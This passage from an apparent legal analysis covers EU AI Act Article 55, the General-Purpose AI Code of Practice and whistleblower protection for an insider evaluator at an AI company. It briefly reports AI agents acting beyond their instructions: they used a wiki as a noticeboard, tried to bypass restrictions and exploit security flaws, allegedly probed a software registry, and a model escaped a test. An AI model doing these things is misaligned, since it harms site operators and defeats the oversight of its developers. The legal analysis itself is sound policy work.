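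In October, the AI Office was investigating both companies over the incidents, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Hardwareluxx, also citing Euronews, writes that the Commission considered the companies' voluntary statements insufficient and demanded more information. A Commission representative argued that the Act can apply when a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market, but experts cited in the article thought it did not apply. The Commission had not found either company in breach at that point.

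### Incidents without an obvious harm

In two other cases involving OpenAI's agents, whether the duty to report applies depends largely on the harm. In one, between 11 May and 2 July 2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for developers as a noticeboard. Outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Some of the agents also tried to bypass their restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leadership had known for weeks.

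It is unclear whether OpenAI reported this incident. The Next Web and ABC Color, both quoting Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, write that it did, but Euractiv writes that it did not. In ABC Color, Regnier says the Commission had received "an incident report" from OpenAI but does not name the incident, so he may have meant the report on Hugging Face. He declined to say when the report arrived, which would have shown whether OpenAI had delayed.

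The other case concerns RubyGems, an online registry of software. Researchers alleged in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm the allegation, and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information. A Commission spokesman told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with the company, but had received no formal report.

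Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. A narrow reading is defensible in both cases under the wording of Article 3(49), since nobody has demonstrated any of the four harms. The Next Web similarly argues, about the wiki, that no reporting deadline obviously applies when a model misbehaves without a concrete consequence. The Code weakens that defence if the agents broke through a site's security, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable even without further harm. A failed attempt would probably be only a near miss.

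An employee who knew about the wiki in June would therefore have had an uncertain case that the company had failed to report a serious incident. She would have had a stronger case that it had breached its duty to mitigate systemic risks if she could show that it knew its agents were acting outside their instructions on someone else's website and let them continue.

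## The legal status of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

The evaluator may find it easier to show that her company broke the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice than that it broke Article 55 of the AI Act. The Code sets out detailed steps for mitigating systemic risks, which Article 55 requires without specifying how. If the company signed the Code, she can compare its commitments with what it did. But the Code is voluntary, so a broken commitment is only evidence that the company may have infringed the Act.

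### The Code's place in the AI Act

Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice for general-purpose AI models. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, and the chapter on safety and security is for providers of models with systemic risk.

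The Code gets its legal effect from Article 55(2) of the EU AI Act. Until a harmonised standard is published, providers of systemic-risk models "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1). A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate other adequate means of compliance. Because providers "may" rely on the Code to "demonstrate" compliance, it is an optional way of proving that they meet their duties, which are still those in Article 55(1).

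A code must also pass an official check that it covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. On 1 August 2025, the Commission and the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state, found the Code adequate. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page calls it "an adequate voluntary tool".

The original Article 56(6) allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" within the Union. The Commission does not appear to have used this power. The European Union's Digital Omnibus removed it but kept the assessment of a code's adequacy. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start fining model providers.

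Even general validity might not have made the Code compulsory, since the EU's data protection law uses the same phrase for codes of conduct that companies are free not to join. Under Article 56(9), if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission can set common rules by implementing act, and those rules would bind every provider. The Commission cannot use this power while the Code counts as adequate.

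Since the amendment, the Commission can no longer formally approve a code, but Article 55(2) still requires alternative means of compliance from providers that do not adhere to an "approved" one. A lawyer could therefore argue that even signatories must demonstrate alternative means. The Commission treats the finding of adequacy as enough. That seems right, because the first sentence of Article 55(2) refers to codes under Article 56 without specifying that they must be approved.

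### Reliance is weaker than a presumption

Article 55(2) of the AI Act reserves the presumption of conformity for European harmonised standards, and only to the extent that a standard covers the obligation in question. Adherence to the Code brings no such presumption, as Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* also gets this right and concludes that the Code "cannot discharge a duty". *Regulating AI Agents* makes the common mistake of saying that compliance with the Code provides a "presumption of conformity" with the Act, as do *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* and the law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

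If a provider followed a harmonised standard, the Commission would have to presume that it complied and would need evidence to show otherwise. Following the Code is good evidence of compliance but doesn't create that presumption. The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* gives August 2027 or later as the expected date for standards, so no provider can claim the presumption for Article 55 yet.

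According to the Code's statement of objectives, in the copy kept by the Future of Life Institute, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. So a manager who tells the evaluator that there can be no breach because the company follows the Code is mistaken, though the manager could fairly say that a breach is less likely.

### Who has signed and who has refused

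In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Fastweb, Domyn, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, but it counts as a signatory for the evaluator's purposes because that chapter covers Article 55.

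Meta, the most prominent company to refuse to sign the Code, announced its decision on 18 July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had also not signed by early 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

Meta has since signed a different code, on AI-generated content (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That code covers the marking and labelling of synthetic images, sound and text, and has no bearing on systemic risk.

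Meta's refusal to sign the Code may soon matter in practice. The Cyprus News Agency report *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) says the Commission confirmed on 30 November 2026 that Meta had told it about the coming EU release of its AI agent Muse. If the model behind the agent has systemic risk, Meta will have to show how it complies with Article 55 without relying on the Code.

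The European Commission says that a signatory may withdraw from the code at any time, so an employee should check the current list of signatories before relying on a company's signature.

### How the Code fills in "mitigate"

Under the Safety and Security chapter, a signatory first writes a safety and security framework that sets out how the company will assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, when it will test, and who is responsible. The company gives the framework to the AI Office, puts it into practice and reviews it regularly.

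Next, the company identifies the risks of each model. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* describes considerable tension during drafting over how much weight to give these other risks relative to the more extreme ones. The four compulsory risks cover fundamental rights only to a very limited extent, under manipulation.

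A risk outside the Code's four named risks may still be systemic under Article 55, but that is harder to prove. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives the example of compound systems, in which several agents each behave acceptably but cause harm together. The paper says the list is unlikely to expand soon to cover them. However, *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Code treats collusion between AI systems as a possible source of risk. An employee worried about a compound system would do best to connect it to a named risk, such as loss of control.

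After analysing the risks, the company compares them with its risk acceptance criteria. The company, not the Code, sets the levels in these criteria. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, explains how it will use them, and justifies why a risk below a given level is acceptable. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, so that the company knows in advance what would change its judgement that the risk is acceptable.

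The company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it treats a model as dangerous if it completes 20 of 40 practice attacks, and the new model completes 18. The score is below the limit, but the testers had one week and real attackers will have months. With a proper margin, the company would probably act as if the model had reached the limit.

A signatory goes ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable under these criteria. If the risks are too high, it must first add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back, and then assess the risks again. This comes close to defining "mitigate" as reducing a risk to a level that the company fixed and justified beforehand. Declaring a risk acceptable in a meeting without checking the criteria does not meet that definition.

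Safety mitigations include filtering the training data, teaching the model to refuse, monitoring what users ask it, and giving access to a few users first. A legal note on Mondaq gives Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example of the last measure, since the company restricted the model to vetted partners to reduce the risk of criminal misuse. Safety mitigations must also withstand deliberate attempts to get around them, so a filter that fails when a user rewords a request would probably not meet this requirement. Security mitigations protect the model, particularly its weights, against outside thieves and disloyal staff.

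Finally, the company explains its decision to the AI Office in a model report. The report covers the tests, the safeguards, the reasons for going ahead and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. An insider with access to it can compare it with the test results she has seen.

Letting each company write its own criteria for unacceptable risk is the weak point. A lenient company could decide that cyber risk becomes unacceptable only if a model can shut down a national power grid without help. Companies must justify their criteria, but this limits leniency only if someone at the AI Office reads the justification critically.

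### What the Code's terms require: the report on Commitment 8

Many of the Code's terms are vague enough for a company and its employees to read them differently. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how a lawyer can interpret them. The Publications Office of the EU dates the report to 28 October and credits it to the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology, without naming individual authors. The AI Office is part of that directorate-general, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*.

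Commitment 8 covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 distinguishes four responsibilities: overseeing how the company manages risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. The framework must describe who has each one. Under Measure 8.2, those people need enough staff, money, information and computing power, and Measure 8.3 calls for a healthy risk culture.

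The report interprets these measures as a court would interpret a statute. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, and then the purpose. It also applies two general principles of EU law, proportionality and *effet utile* (the principle that a provision should have a practical effect), and draws on best practice from other safety-critical industries. From this it develops a set of priorities and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

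Suppose the evaluator's company makes its head of product both the owner of the cyber risk and the person who gives assurance that the risk is under control. The ordinary meaning of "allocate" in Measure 8.1 does not rule this out, but the measure lists the two responsibilities separately, and checking one's own work has little practical effect. A reader using the report's methods would probably conclude that the company departed from the measure. Proportionality might excuse some overlap in a start-up with 30 employees, but hardly in a company with 3,000.

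These methods do not turn the Code into law, since lawyers read contracts and insurance policies in much the same way. The report helps to establish whether a company has departed from the Code, but a departure does not necessarily infringe Article 55. A badly drawn chart of responsibilities, for example, does not prove that anyone failed to mitigate a risk, although it may explain why nobody acted on the evaluator's results.

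Measure 8.3 concerns her more directly. Under the Code, one sign of a healthy risk culture is that the company does not retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. This is wider than the Directive because the information need not concern a breach, but it is a voluntary promise. If the company dismissed her for reporting a risk that it had handled lawfully, it would depart from the Code, but the Directive might still not protect her.

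### A signatory that departs from the Code

With some exceptions, the Code calls for both outside experts and the company's own staff to test a model. A signatory that uses only its own staff when no exception applies has departed from the Code, but that alone does not infringe the AI Act, because the Act allows internal testing.

The same reasoning applies to the other measures. Article 101 allows fines for infringing the provisions of the Act, and the Code is not one of them. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* describes a signature as a signal of "intent to adhere", which is weaker than a binding undertaking. The legislature has provided ways to make a company's commitments binding, but they require a decision by the AI Office or the Commission, and signing the Code involves no such decision. Under Article 75b, added in 2026, the AI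 Office can make commitments about certain AI systems binding by decision, and Article 75c provides for fines if the company breaks them. Article 93(3) also allows the Commission to make a provider's commitments on systemic risk binding.

How strongly a departure from the Code suggests a failure to mitigate depends on the measure. A model report that arrives three days late is almost no evidence of such a failure, and in-house testing is weak evidence if the tests were rigorous. Releasing a model whose risk is unacceptable under the company's own criteria, without doing anything else to reduce that risk, is close to proof. The company would have to argue that its criteria were wrong and explain why it discovered this only when a model failed them.

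A company that departs from the Code also loses its easiest way to prove compliance. It has to show that it complied by other adequate means, which is often possible. For example, it may have replaced a filter with identity checks that stop more attackers. An insider who has found a departure would therefore benefit from finding out what the company did instead. If it did nothing, she has a strong case under Article 55.

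Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account a provider's commitments in a code of practice when it sets a fine, but does not specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A provider that kept nearly all its commitments can reasonably ask for a reduction, but one that knowingly dropped a safeguard will find it hard to deny negligence, because it had agreed in writing that the safeguard was needed.

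The European Commission said it would show some patience with signatories that could not implement everything at once and treat them as acting in good faith, because they had little time after the Code's publication. By the autumn of 2026, that was a weak justification for a company that had signed in the summer of 2025.

### A signatory that meets the Code while the risk remains

Suppose instead that the evaluator's company has followed every step. Her results put the model in the second-highest tier, the company added the safeguards its framework requires for that tier, and outside testers confirmed that the safeguards work. She still believes the model will help criminals, and she may be right.

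The company has followed the code, so she has no departure from it to report, and her case under Article 55 is weak. If the mitigation duty is an obligation of conduct, following a code that the Commission has found adequate is about the best available evidence of a proper effort. If it is an obligation of result, the company could still be in breach when the remaining risk is too high, because following the code does not conclusively prove compliance.

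To get further, she needs evidence that was not captured under the Code, for example that the tests missed a type of attack or that the company learned something new after release. The criteria may also be so lenient that no competent provider would accept them, but then the company has probably not met the Code, since it must be able to justify its criteria. Filling in every form while defeating the purpose of the rules is a separate problem, which falls under the second limb of the Directive's definition.

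The Commission is unlikely to fine a company that followed the code in good faith, even if it finds an infringement. To impose a fine, it must show intent or negligence, and the company can point to the Commission's own assessment that the code is adequate. The company could also invoke legitimate expectations, the EU principle that an authority should honour the precise assurances it has given. That argument would fail if the company had hidden test results from the AI Office. The Commission could still order further mitigation without imposing a fine.

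### A company that never signed

A company does not break the law by ignoring the Code. The Act allows it to comply by other means, and the Commission cannot fine it merely for lacking the framework document that the Code calls for. An employee of a non-signatory who reports only that "we do not follow the Code" has therefore not reported a breach of the law.

But the duty in Article 55(2) to demonstrate other adequate means is part of the Act and binds such a company directly. If the company has no tests, policy or safeguards to show in place of the Code's, it has probably infringed both paragraphs of Article 55. The Act sets no deadline for demonstrating them, so a company could argue that it only has to produce the evidence when the Commission asks for it, though it would still need to have taken the measures by then.

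The European Commission expects companies that have not signed the Code to report their measures and explain how these satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis that compares the measures with the Code. The Act does not mention a gap analysis, so refusing to write one is not a breach, but it makes compliance harder to show. If ten competitors run a certain test on every new model, a company that skips it needs a reason, even if it has not signed the Code.

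An insider can also use the Code as a record of what experts considered good practice in July 2025. It is better evidence for basic steps, such as testing for cyber risk before release, than for details, such as the number of days allowed for a report. Where the Code goes beyond the Act, as Meta claims it does, a non-signatory's departure from it is not evidence of a breach of Article 55.

A company that has not signed the Code has made no commitments under it that the Commission could count in its favour when setting a fine. The Commission also warns that such companies may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Each request adds legal risk because Article 101 separately allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers and for refusing access.

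### A company that breaks its own published framework

Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, including some that have not signed the Code. Meta, for example, published one in February 2025. Suppose the evaluator's company promised in its framework not to release a model with dangerous cyber capabilities until a separate team had approved the safeguards, and then released the new model without that approval.

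A signatory that breaks its own framework also departs from the Code, because signatories commit to implementing their frameworks. Any other company that does so breaks a promise. Neither infringes EU law merely by breaking its own framework, since a company cannot add to the AI Act by publishing a policy. Treating every such breach as an infringement would also reward vagueness, because a company that promised little could hardly break its framework, while a careful company that made ambitious commitments could be fined for missing any of them.

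The framework can be more useful than the Code as evidence, though, because it is specific to the company and records what its experts thought necessary before they knew how this model would perform. If the company argues that the separate approval was unnecessary, the evaluator can ask why it thought otherwise in March. The company may have a good answer, for instance that a newer test serves the same purpose better.

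Companies also revise their frameworks, and the timing of a revision matters a great deal. A company that dropped the approval requirement in June, gave reasons and told the AI Office has simply changed its policy. If it dropped the requirement the day after the evaluator's results came in and released the model two days later, the revision looks like a way to avoid the results. Dated copies of both versions of the framework would be valuable evidence.

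The framework also affects the fine, because it shows what the company knew. If the company's website described a safeguard as essential, the company will struggle to argue that leaving it out was an oversight.

Consumer law offers another route in some cases. Under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, a trader can mislead consumers by breaking a firm, verifiable commitment in a code of conduct that it advertises as binding. The Whistleblower Directive's Annex lists that law, so reporting such a breach does not depend on Article 87. However, the broken commitment must be likely to affect what an average consumer decides to buy. The rule might cover a company that promotes a chatbot subscription by saying it follows the Code, but probably not one that mentions its framework only in a technical document.

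### Whether the Code has become binding in practice

All of this assumes that the Code is voluntary, and there are good reasons to doubt that it still is in practice. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) calls it the "default" way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, expects other companies to measure themselves against it, and chairs the taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply it. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, by the think tank interface, treats the Code as showing how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A company that departs from the Code therefore attracts the Commission's attention whether or not it has signed.

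Some descriptions of the Code use more mandatory language than the Code itself. The Code says that signatories "commit" to actions, but *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) says they "must" take them, and the Publications Office's summary of the report on Commitment 8 refers to what providers "are required" to do. Mishcon de Reya saw signs in the Code's structure that it could inspire a binding framework.

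These points show that ignoring the Code has significant consequences for a provider, but it can still be lawful. The Directive's first limb requires an unlawful act or omission, so those consequences cannot by themselves make a departure from the Code reportable under that limb. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, quotes the Code's description of its role as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". The 2026 amendment supports the same conclusion, because Parliament and the Council had a year's experience of the Code when they removed the one provision that might have given it wider force.

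The argument for giving the Code legal weight is stronger when the Code is used as evidence of what the law requires. The Court of Justice has held since 1989 that national courts must take EU recommendations into account where these help to interpret binding rules, although recommendations create no rights or duties. The Code is not formally a recommendation, but a court that has to decide what "mitigate" means will find little else as detailed. As more companies follow the Code, its basic steps also become ordinary professional practice, and a provider that omits them will find it harder to argue that it made a proper effort.

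The Code could therefore determine the outcome of many cases, but Article 55 remains the only rule that a company can infringe. If the evaluator writes that her company "violated the Code of Practice", the compliance department can correctly reply that the Code is voluntary. It can't give that reply if she writes that the company failed to mitigate a systemic risk as Article 55 requires, that the risk was unacceptable under the company's own criteria, and that the company released the model without any other safeguard.

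## Breach in its second sense: acts that defeat the purpose of the rules

A company can obey the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. The Whistleblower Directive covers some conduct of this kind. Under Article 5(1)(ii) of the European Union's consolidated text, breaches also include acts or omissions that defeat "the object or the purpose of the rules". An employee who reports such a breach does not have to show that anything unlawful happened.

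The second limb of the definition seems to offer the evaluator a way around her difficulties with Article 55 of the AI Act. If she cannot show that a weak filter breaks the mitigation duty, she could argue that it defeats the duty's purpose. Whether that argument works depends on how much the second limb covers. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on this, and no national judgment seems to have settled it.

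### How "abuse of law" became a kind of breach

The wording comes from the European Commission's April 2018 proposal to Parliament and the Council of the European Union. Under the proposal, a breach could be either an "unlawful activity" or an "abuse of law". Unlawful activities were acts or omissions contrary to Union law. Abuse of law meant acts or omissions that fell within the scope of Union law and did "not appear to be unlawful in formal terms", but defeated the object or purpose of the applicable rules.

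The clearest example in the proposal is corporate tax. A multinational might set up a company without staff in a low-tax country and pay it large sums to use a trademark. Each payment may comply with the tax code, but together they let the multinational avoid the tax. The proposal covered arrangements made to obtain a tax advantage that defeats the purpose of the tax law.

The Commission's explanatory memorandum is more loosely worded. It opens with the remark that unlawful activities and abuse of law can take forms "such as corruption or fraud, malpractice or negligence". Negligence is more naturally an example of unlawful activity than of abuse. A lawyer might still cite the remark to show that the Commission had a wide idea of abuse, because negligence is very different from a tax scheme.

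Parliament and the national governments negotiated the final text in early 2019. A working table of 22 February sets out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the Council of the European Union, along with the emerging compromise. Parliament wanted the recital on abuse of law to include acts that "constitute a danger or potential threat to the public interest". The Council wanted it to refer to "abusive practices" as determined by the case law of the Court of Justice. The compromise uses the Council's wording and leaves out Parliament's addition. It also leaves out a sentence Parliament wanted in the first recital, which would have said that the Directive enables people to report "threats to the public interest" as well as breaches.

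The compromise column also contains the two-part definition of "breaches", almost exactly as it stands today. That definition does not include the term "abuse of law", and the final Directive does not define the term anywhere. Recital 42 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) still counts abusive practices, as defined in the Court's case law, as breaches.

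### The Court's test for abuse

The leading case is *Emsland-Stärke* (C-110/99), from 2000. A German company exported starch products to Switzerland and claimed the export refunds then available under EU farm policy. The goods cleared Swiss customs and went straight back to Germany, unaltered and on the same means of transport. The company had met the formal conditions for a refund, because the goods had left the Community and entered another country's market.

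The Court held that the authorities could still reclaim the money if they proved two things. The circumstances had to show that the purpose of the rules had not been achieved, despite formal compliance. The authorities also had to show that the company intended to gain an advantage by artificially creating the conditions for obtaining it. The Court added that collusion between the exporter and the Swiss buyer could be evidence of that intention.

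*Halifax* (C-255/02, 2006) concerned value added tax (VAT). Halifax was a British bank that could recover less than 5% of the VAT it paid, because most banking services are exempt. It wanted to build call centres on four sites and routed the work through other companies in its group so that the group could recover all the VAT. The Court applied much the same test. The tax advantage had to be contrary to the purpose of the rules, and objective factors had to show that obtaining it was the essential aim of the transactions.

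Two limits in *Halifax* matter for AI companies. First, a business may choose the structure that keeps its tax low, and a transaction is not abusive if it has some explanation other than the tax advantage. Second, the Court held that a finding of abuse should lead to repayment, and that a penalty would need a clear and unambiguous legal basis. If the European Commission found that a company had abused the AI Act, it could probably hold the company to the duty it had tried to avoid, but a fine would be harder to justify because Article 101 requires an infringement.

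The doctrine also applies outside taxes and subsidies. *Kratzer* (C-423/15, 2016) concerned a man who may have applied for a trainee post only to be rejected and claim compensation for discrimination. The Court held that EU equality law does not protect someone who applies for that purpose, and that such conduct could be an abuse. A company that avoids a safety duty, and with it months of testing, also plainly gains something, though this is a less familiar kind of advantage than a refund or a compensation payment.

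### A narrow and a broad reading

On a narrow reading, the second limb covers only abusive practices as the Court defines them. The conduct must formally comply with the rule, defeat its purpose, and aim at an advantage that the company creates artificially. On a broad reading, it covers any act or omission that defeats a rule's purpose, whatever the company intended. Lax mitigation could then be a breach even if it was lawful.

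The wording of Article 5(1)(ii) favours the broad reading. It does not mention abuse, artificiality or intention. It also covers omissions, and it is hard to create artificial conditions by doing nothing. The Directive's provision on corporate tax, Article 2(1)(c), refers to arrangements "the purpose of which is to obtain a tax advantage", so the legislature evidently knew how to require an aim but did not do so in Article 5.

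Even on the broad reading, however, an employee could not report every safeguard she considers too weak, because the act must defeat the purpose of the rules. A filter that stops 80% of requests for help with an attack serves the purpose of Article 55 imperfectly but does not defeat it. If the filter stopped nothing, it would defeat that purpose, but a company that knowingly relied on it would very probably have broken the mitigation duty already.

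Recital 42 contains support for both readings. Its reference to case law supports the narrow one. But after "namely", it describes conduct that looks formally lawful and defeats the purpose of the law, without mentioning an aim. Under the recital, the notion of breach also "includes" abusive practices, which leaves room for other things. The narrow reading still makes better sense of the recital as a whole, because the drafters had no reason to mention the Court's definition if they wanted a different one. That reading is also consistent with the article, since applying the Court's own test involves deciding whether the conduct defeated the purpose of the rules.

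The drafting history is the strongest argument for the narrow reading. Parliament asked for protection for people who report a danger to the public interest and did not get it. A second limb that covered every lawful failure to reduce a risk would restore most of what Parliament gave up. The negotiators took the words "abuse of law" out of the definition, which a supporter of the broad reading could cite, but the same table has "abusive practices" in the recital, so they seem to have moved the idea rather than dropped it.

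Legal certainty supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. Member states must punish retaliation, so a company needs to know in advance which reports the Directive protects. On the broad reading, it would have to predict how a court would describe the purpose of a rule. This is difficult with the AI Act because the aims in Article 1 include both a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and support for innovation. A manager could argue that an early release serves the second aim. But a wide definition does little harm to a company that never punishes people for reporting. The uncertainty is at least as bad for the employee, who has to decide whether to report before any court has ruled.

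Human rights law provides some support for the broad reading. According to recital 31, the EU Directive draws on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of expression. In *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023), that court ruled in favour of Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accountancy firm PwC. Luxembourg's courts had fined him €1,000 for giving a journalist clients' tax documents. The judges accepted that the public can have an interest in learning about conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or simply controversial, although this interest weighs less than it does for unlawful conduct.

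The judgment could help an employee who exposes a danger that breaks no law, but it does not establish what "breach" means in the Directive. The Strasbourg court weighs the interests in each case, so she would not know the outcome in advance. Under the Directive, an employee who meets the conditions has a fixed set of protections, including the rule that the employer must justify any measure against her.

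Some national laws adopt the narrow reading of this second sense. Germany's 2023 whistleblower statute covers conduct that is abusive (*missbräuchlich*) because it runs counter to the aim or purpose of the rules. An evaluator there would therefore find it hard to persuade a labour court that a well-meant but weak safeguard is a breach in this sense. National law cannot protect her less than the Directive requires, but if the narrow reading is correct, the German wording is a fair summary of it.

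On balance, the narrow reading is better. Employees also lose less under it than they might fear, because the first limb already covers most lax mitigation. Article 55 requires a proper effort, and a court would judge that effort objectively. If a company sets its risk acceptance criteria under the Code of Practice so leniently that no model could fail them, it has probably not made such an effort. The broad reading would mainly add cases in which the company made a proper effort and some risk remained. The law accepts that remaining risk, so it is hard to see how leaving it in place could defeat the law's purpose.

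### The word "infringements" in Article 87

An employer's lawyer may object that only the first limb of the definition of breach applies to the AI Act. Article 87 applies the Directive to the reporting of "infringements" of the Act, and to infringe a regulation normally means to break it. On this view, a company that only defeats the Act's purpose has not infringed it.

Article 101 of the AI Act strengthens the objection. It uses "infringed" for conduct that the Commission can fine, where the word clearly means that a company broke a provision, and courts usually assume that a word has one meaning throughout a law. The Digital Markets Act also has an article that applies the Directive, but the English version of that article refers to "breaches". The lawyer could argue that the legislature chose a narrower word for the AI Act two years later.

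The difference between "infringements" in Article 87 of the AI Act and "breaches" in the Directive looks like an accident of English drafting, because the German, French, Italian and Spanish versions each use the same word in both laws. The French word is *violations*, the Italian *violazioni* and the Spanish *infracciones*. The German word is *Verstöße*, which the German version of the Digital Markets Act also uses. A German reader would have no reason to suspect that Article 87 leaves out half of the Directive's definition. All official languages of the EU have equal authority, and the Court of Justice does not let one version decide a question when the others differ.

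Even in English, the Directive does not distinguish "breach" from "infringement". Recital 17 refers to "competition law infringements" and, in the next sentence, to breaches relating to competition law. Recital 14 mentions breaches of the rules on network security and then "any infringement" of the rules on data protection. The phrase "breaches of Union law" in the Directive's title would by itself also suggest broken rules, but Article 5 gives "breaches" a wider meaning. If conduct that defeats a law's purpose can count as a breach of Union law, it can also count as an infringement of the AI Act for reporting purposes.

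The use of "infringed" in Article 101 is harder to explain away. But Article 101 authorises fines, which need a precise legal basis, whereas Article 87 applies another law's system of protection, so its key term naturally takes its meaning from that law. The objection therefore probably fails, but until a court has rejected it, an employee is safer if she can also describe the conduct as unlawful.

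### Tests that cannot reveal a known danger

Suppose the evaluator's team ran an informal trial in August in which the model broke into about 5% of the practice networks on a single attempt. Real attackers can try many times. If each attempt on a network independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. For the official evaluation, the head of testing chooses a well-known benchmark that allows one attempt per network. The model scores 5%, and the company concludes in its risk file that the model is of little use to attackers.

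The company's conduct is probably unlawful even though it ran a recognised test and reported the score correctly, so the evaluator may not need the second sense of breach. Article 55(1)(a) requires adversarial testing that aims to identify and mitigate systemic risks, but the head of testing chose this benchmark because it would not identify one. Article 55(1)(b) also requires the company to assess possible systemic risks, and it left this risk out of its assessment despite knowing about it from the August trial.

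The second limb would matter if a court read the rules more literally, so that any recognised protocol satisfied point (a) and any written assessment satisfied point (b). The evaluator would then have a good example of abuse in the Court's sense, because the company complied formally, the tests did not serve their purpose, and the company produced a low score so that it could release the model without a safeguard. The company's aim would be the hardest part to show. An email in which the head of testing asks for "something it will pass" would show it, and so might a draft plan that allowed 50 attempts until the August trial results arrived.

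The company might answer that it chose the benchmark because its competitors use it, which makes the scores comparable. Under *Halifax*, a genuine reason of this kind would defeat the claim of abuse. It would not defeat the claim on the broad reading, because the benchmark would miss the danger whatever the company's reason for choosing it. Even if the abuse claim failed, the evaluator could still argue under the first limb that a competent provider would have put the August results in the file next to the benchmark score.

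Volkswagen provided a well-known example of this kind of conduct. It admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. The Commission's 2018 proposal to the Council of the European Union lists car emission testing among the areas where EU law existed but was not applied effectively. EU law on car emissions expressly bans "defeat devices", with narrow exceptions, so an engineer who reported one would be reporting an unlawful act. The AI Act does not expressly ban tests that a company chose for their blind spots, so someone reporting such tests would have to rely on the stated aim of adversarial testing in Article 55(1)(a) to show a breach.

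### A serious incident under another name

Suppose an agent built on the company's model changes the settings at a water utility's pumping stations and burns out 30 motors. The company's incident team records this as a serious incident, but its legal department renames the file "customer configuration issue", and nobody tells the AI Office.

Renaming the file belongs under the first limb. The duty to report depends on what happened, not on the file's title. If the event meets the definition of a serious incident, the company has failed to report it. An employee who saw the file before and after can also report the renaming as an attempt to conceal the breach. The same is true if the legal department splits the €1.2 million of damage that the agent caused in one night into 30 files of €40,000 each. A court would look at the whole event to decide whether the damage is serious harm to property.

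A company that arranges not to learn of serious incidents is harder to classify. Suppose it sets up a subsidiary to handle complaints from European customers and tells the subsidiary to pass on only monthly totals. The company can then truthfully say that it has reported every serious incident it knew about. This resembles the scheme in *Halifax*, where the bank used intermediary companies to get around an unwelcome rule. The AI Office does not learn of grave harm, which defeats the purpose of the reporting duty, and the company created its own ignorance.

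Even here, the first limb may be enough, because Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers to keep track of serious incidents. A company that tells its complaints office to withhold the details is hardly keeping track of them. The second limb is a useful alternative if a court finds that monthly totals count as keeping track, even if poorly. The subsidiary may have an ordinary explanation, such as staff who speak the customers' languages. The instruction to withhold the details is much harder to explain, so the employee should concentrate on that.

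The two readings lead to different results when the company has not arranged the facts to avoid reporting. Suppose the agent causes a six-hour power cut across a city, and the company does not report it because the disruption was not irreversible. On the narrow reading, there is no abuse, because the company is relying on the definition as the legislature wrote it and did nothing to bring the facts outside it. On the broad reading, an employee could argue that failing to report a city-wide power cut defeats the purpose of incident reporting. She would have a point about the policy, but if her argument succeeded, the word "irreversible" would no longer limit what employees can report as a breach.

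### A training run planned to stay under the threshold

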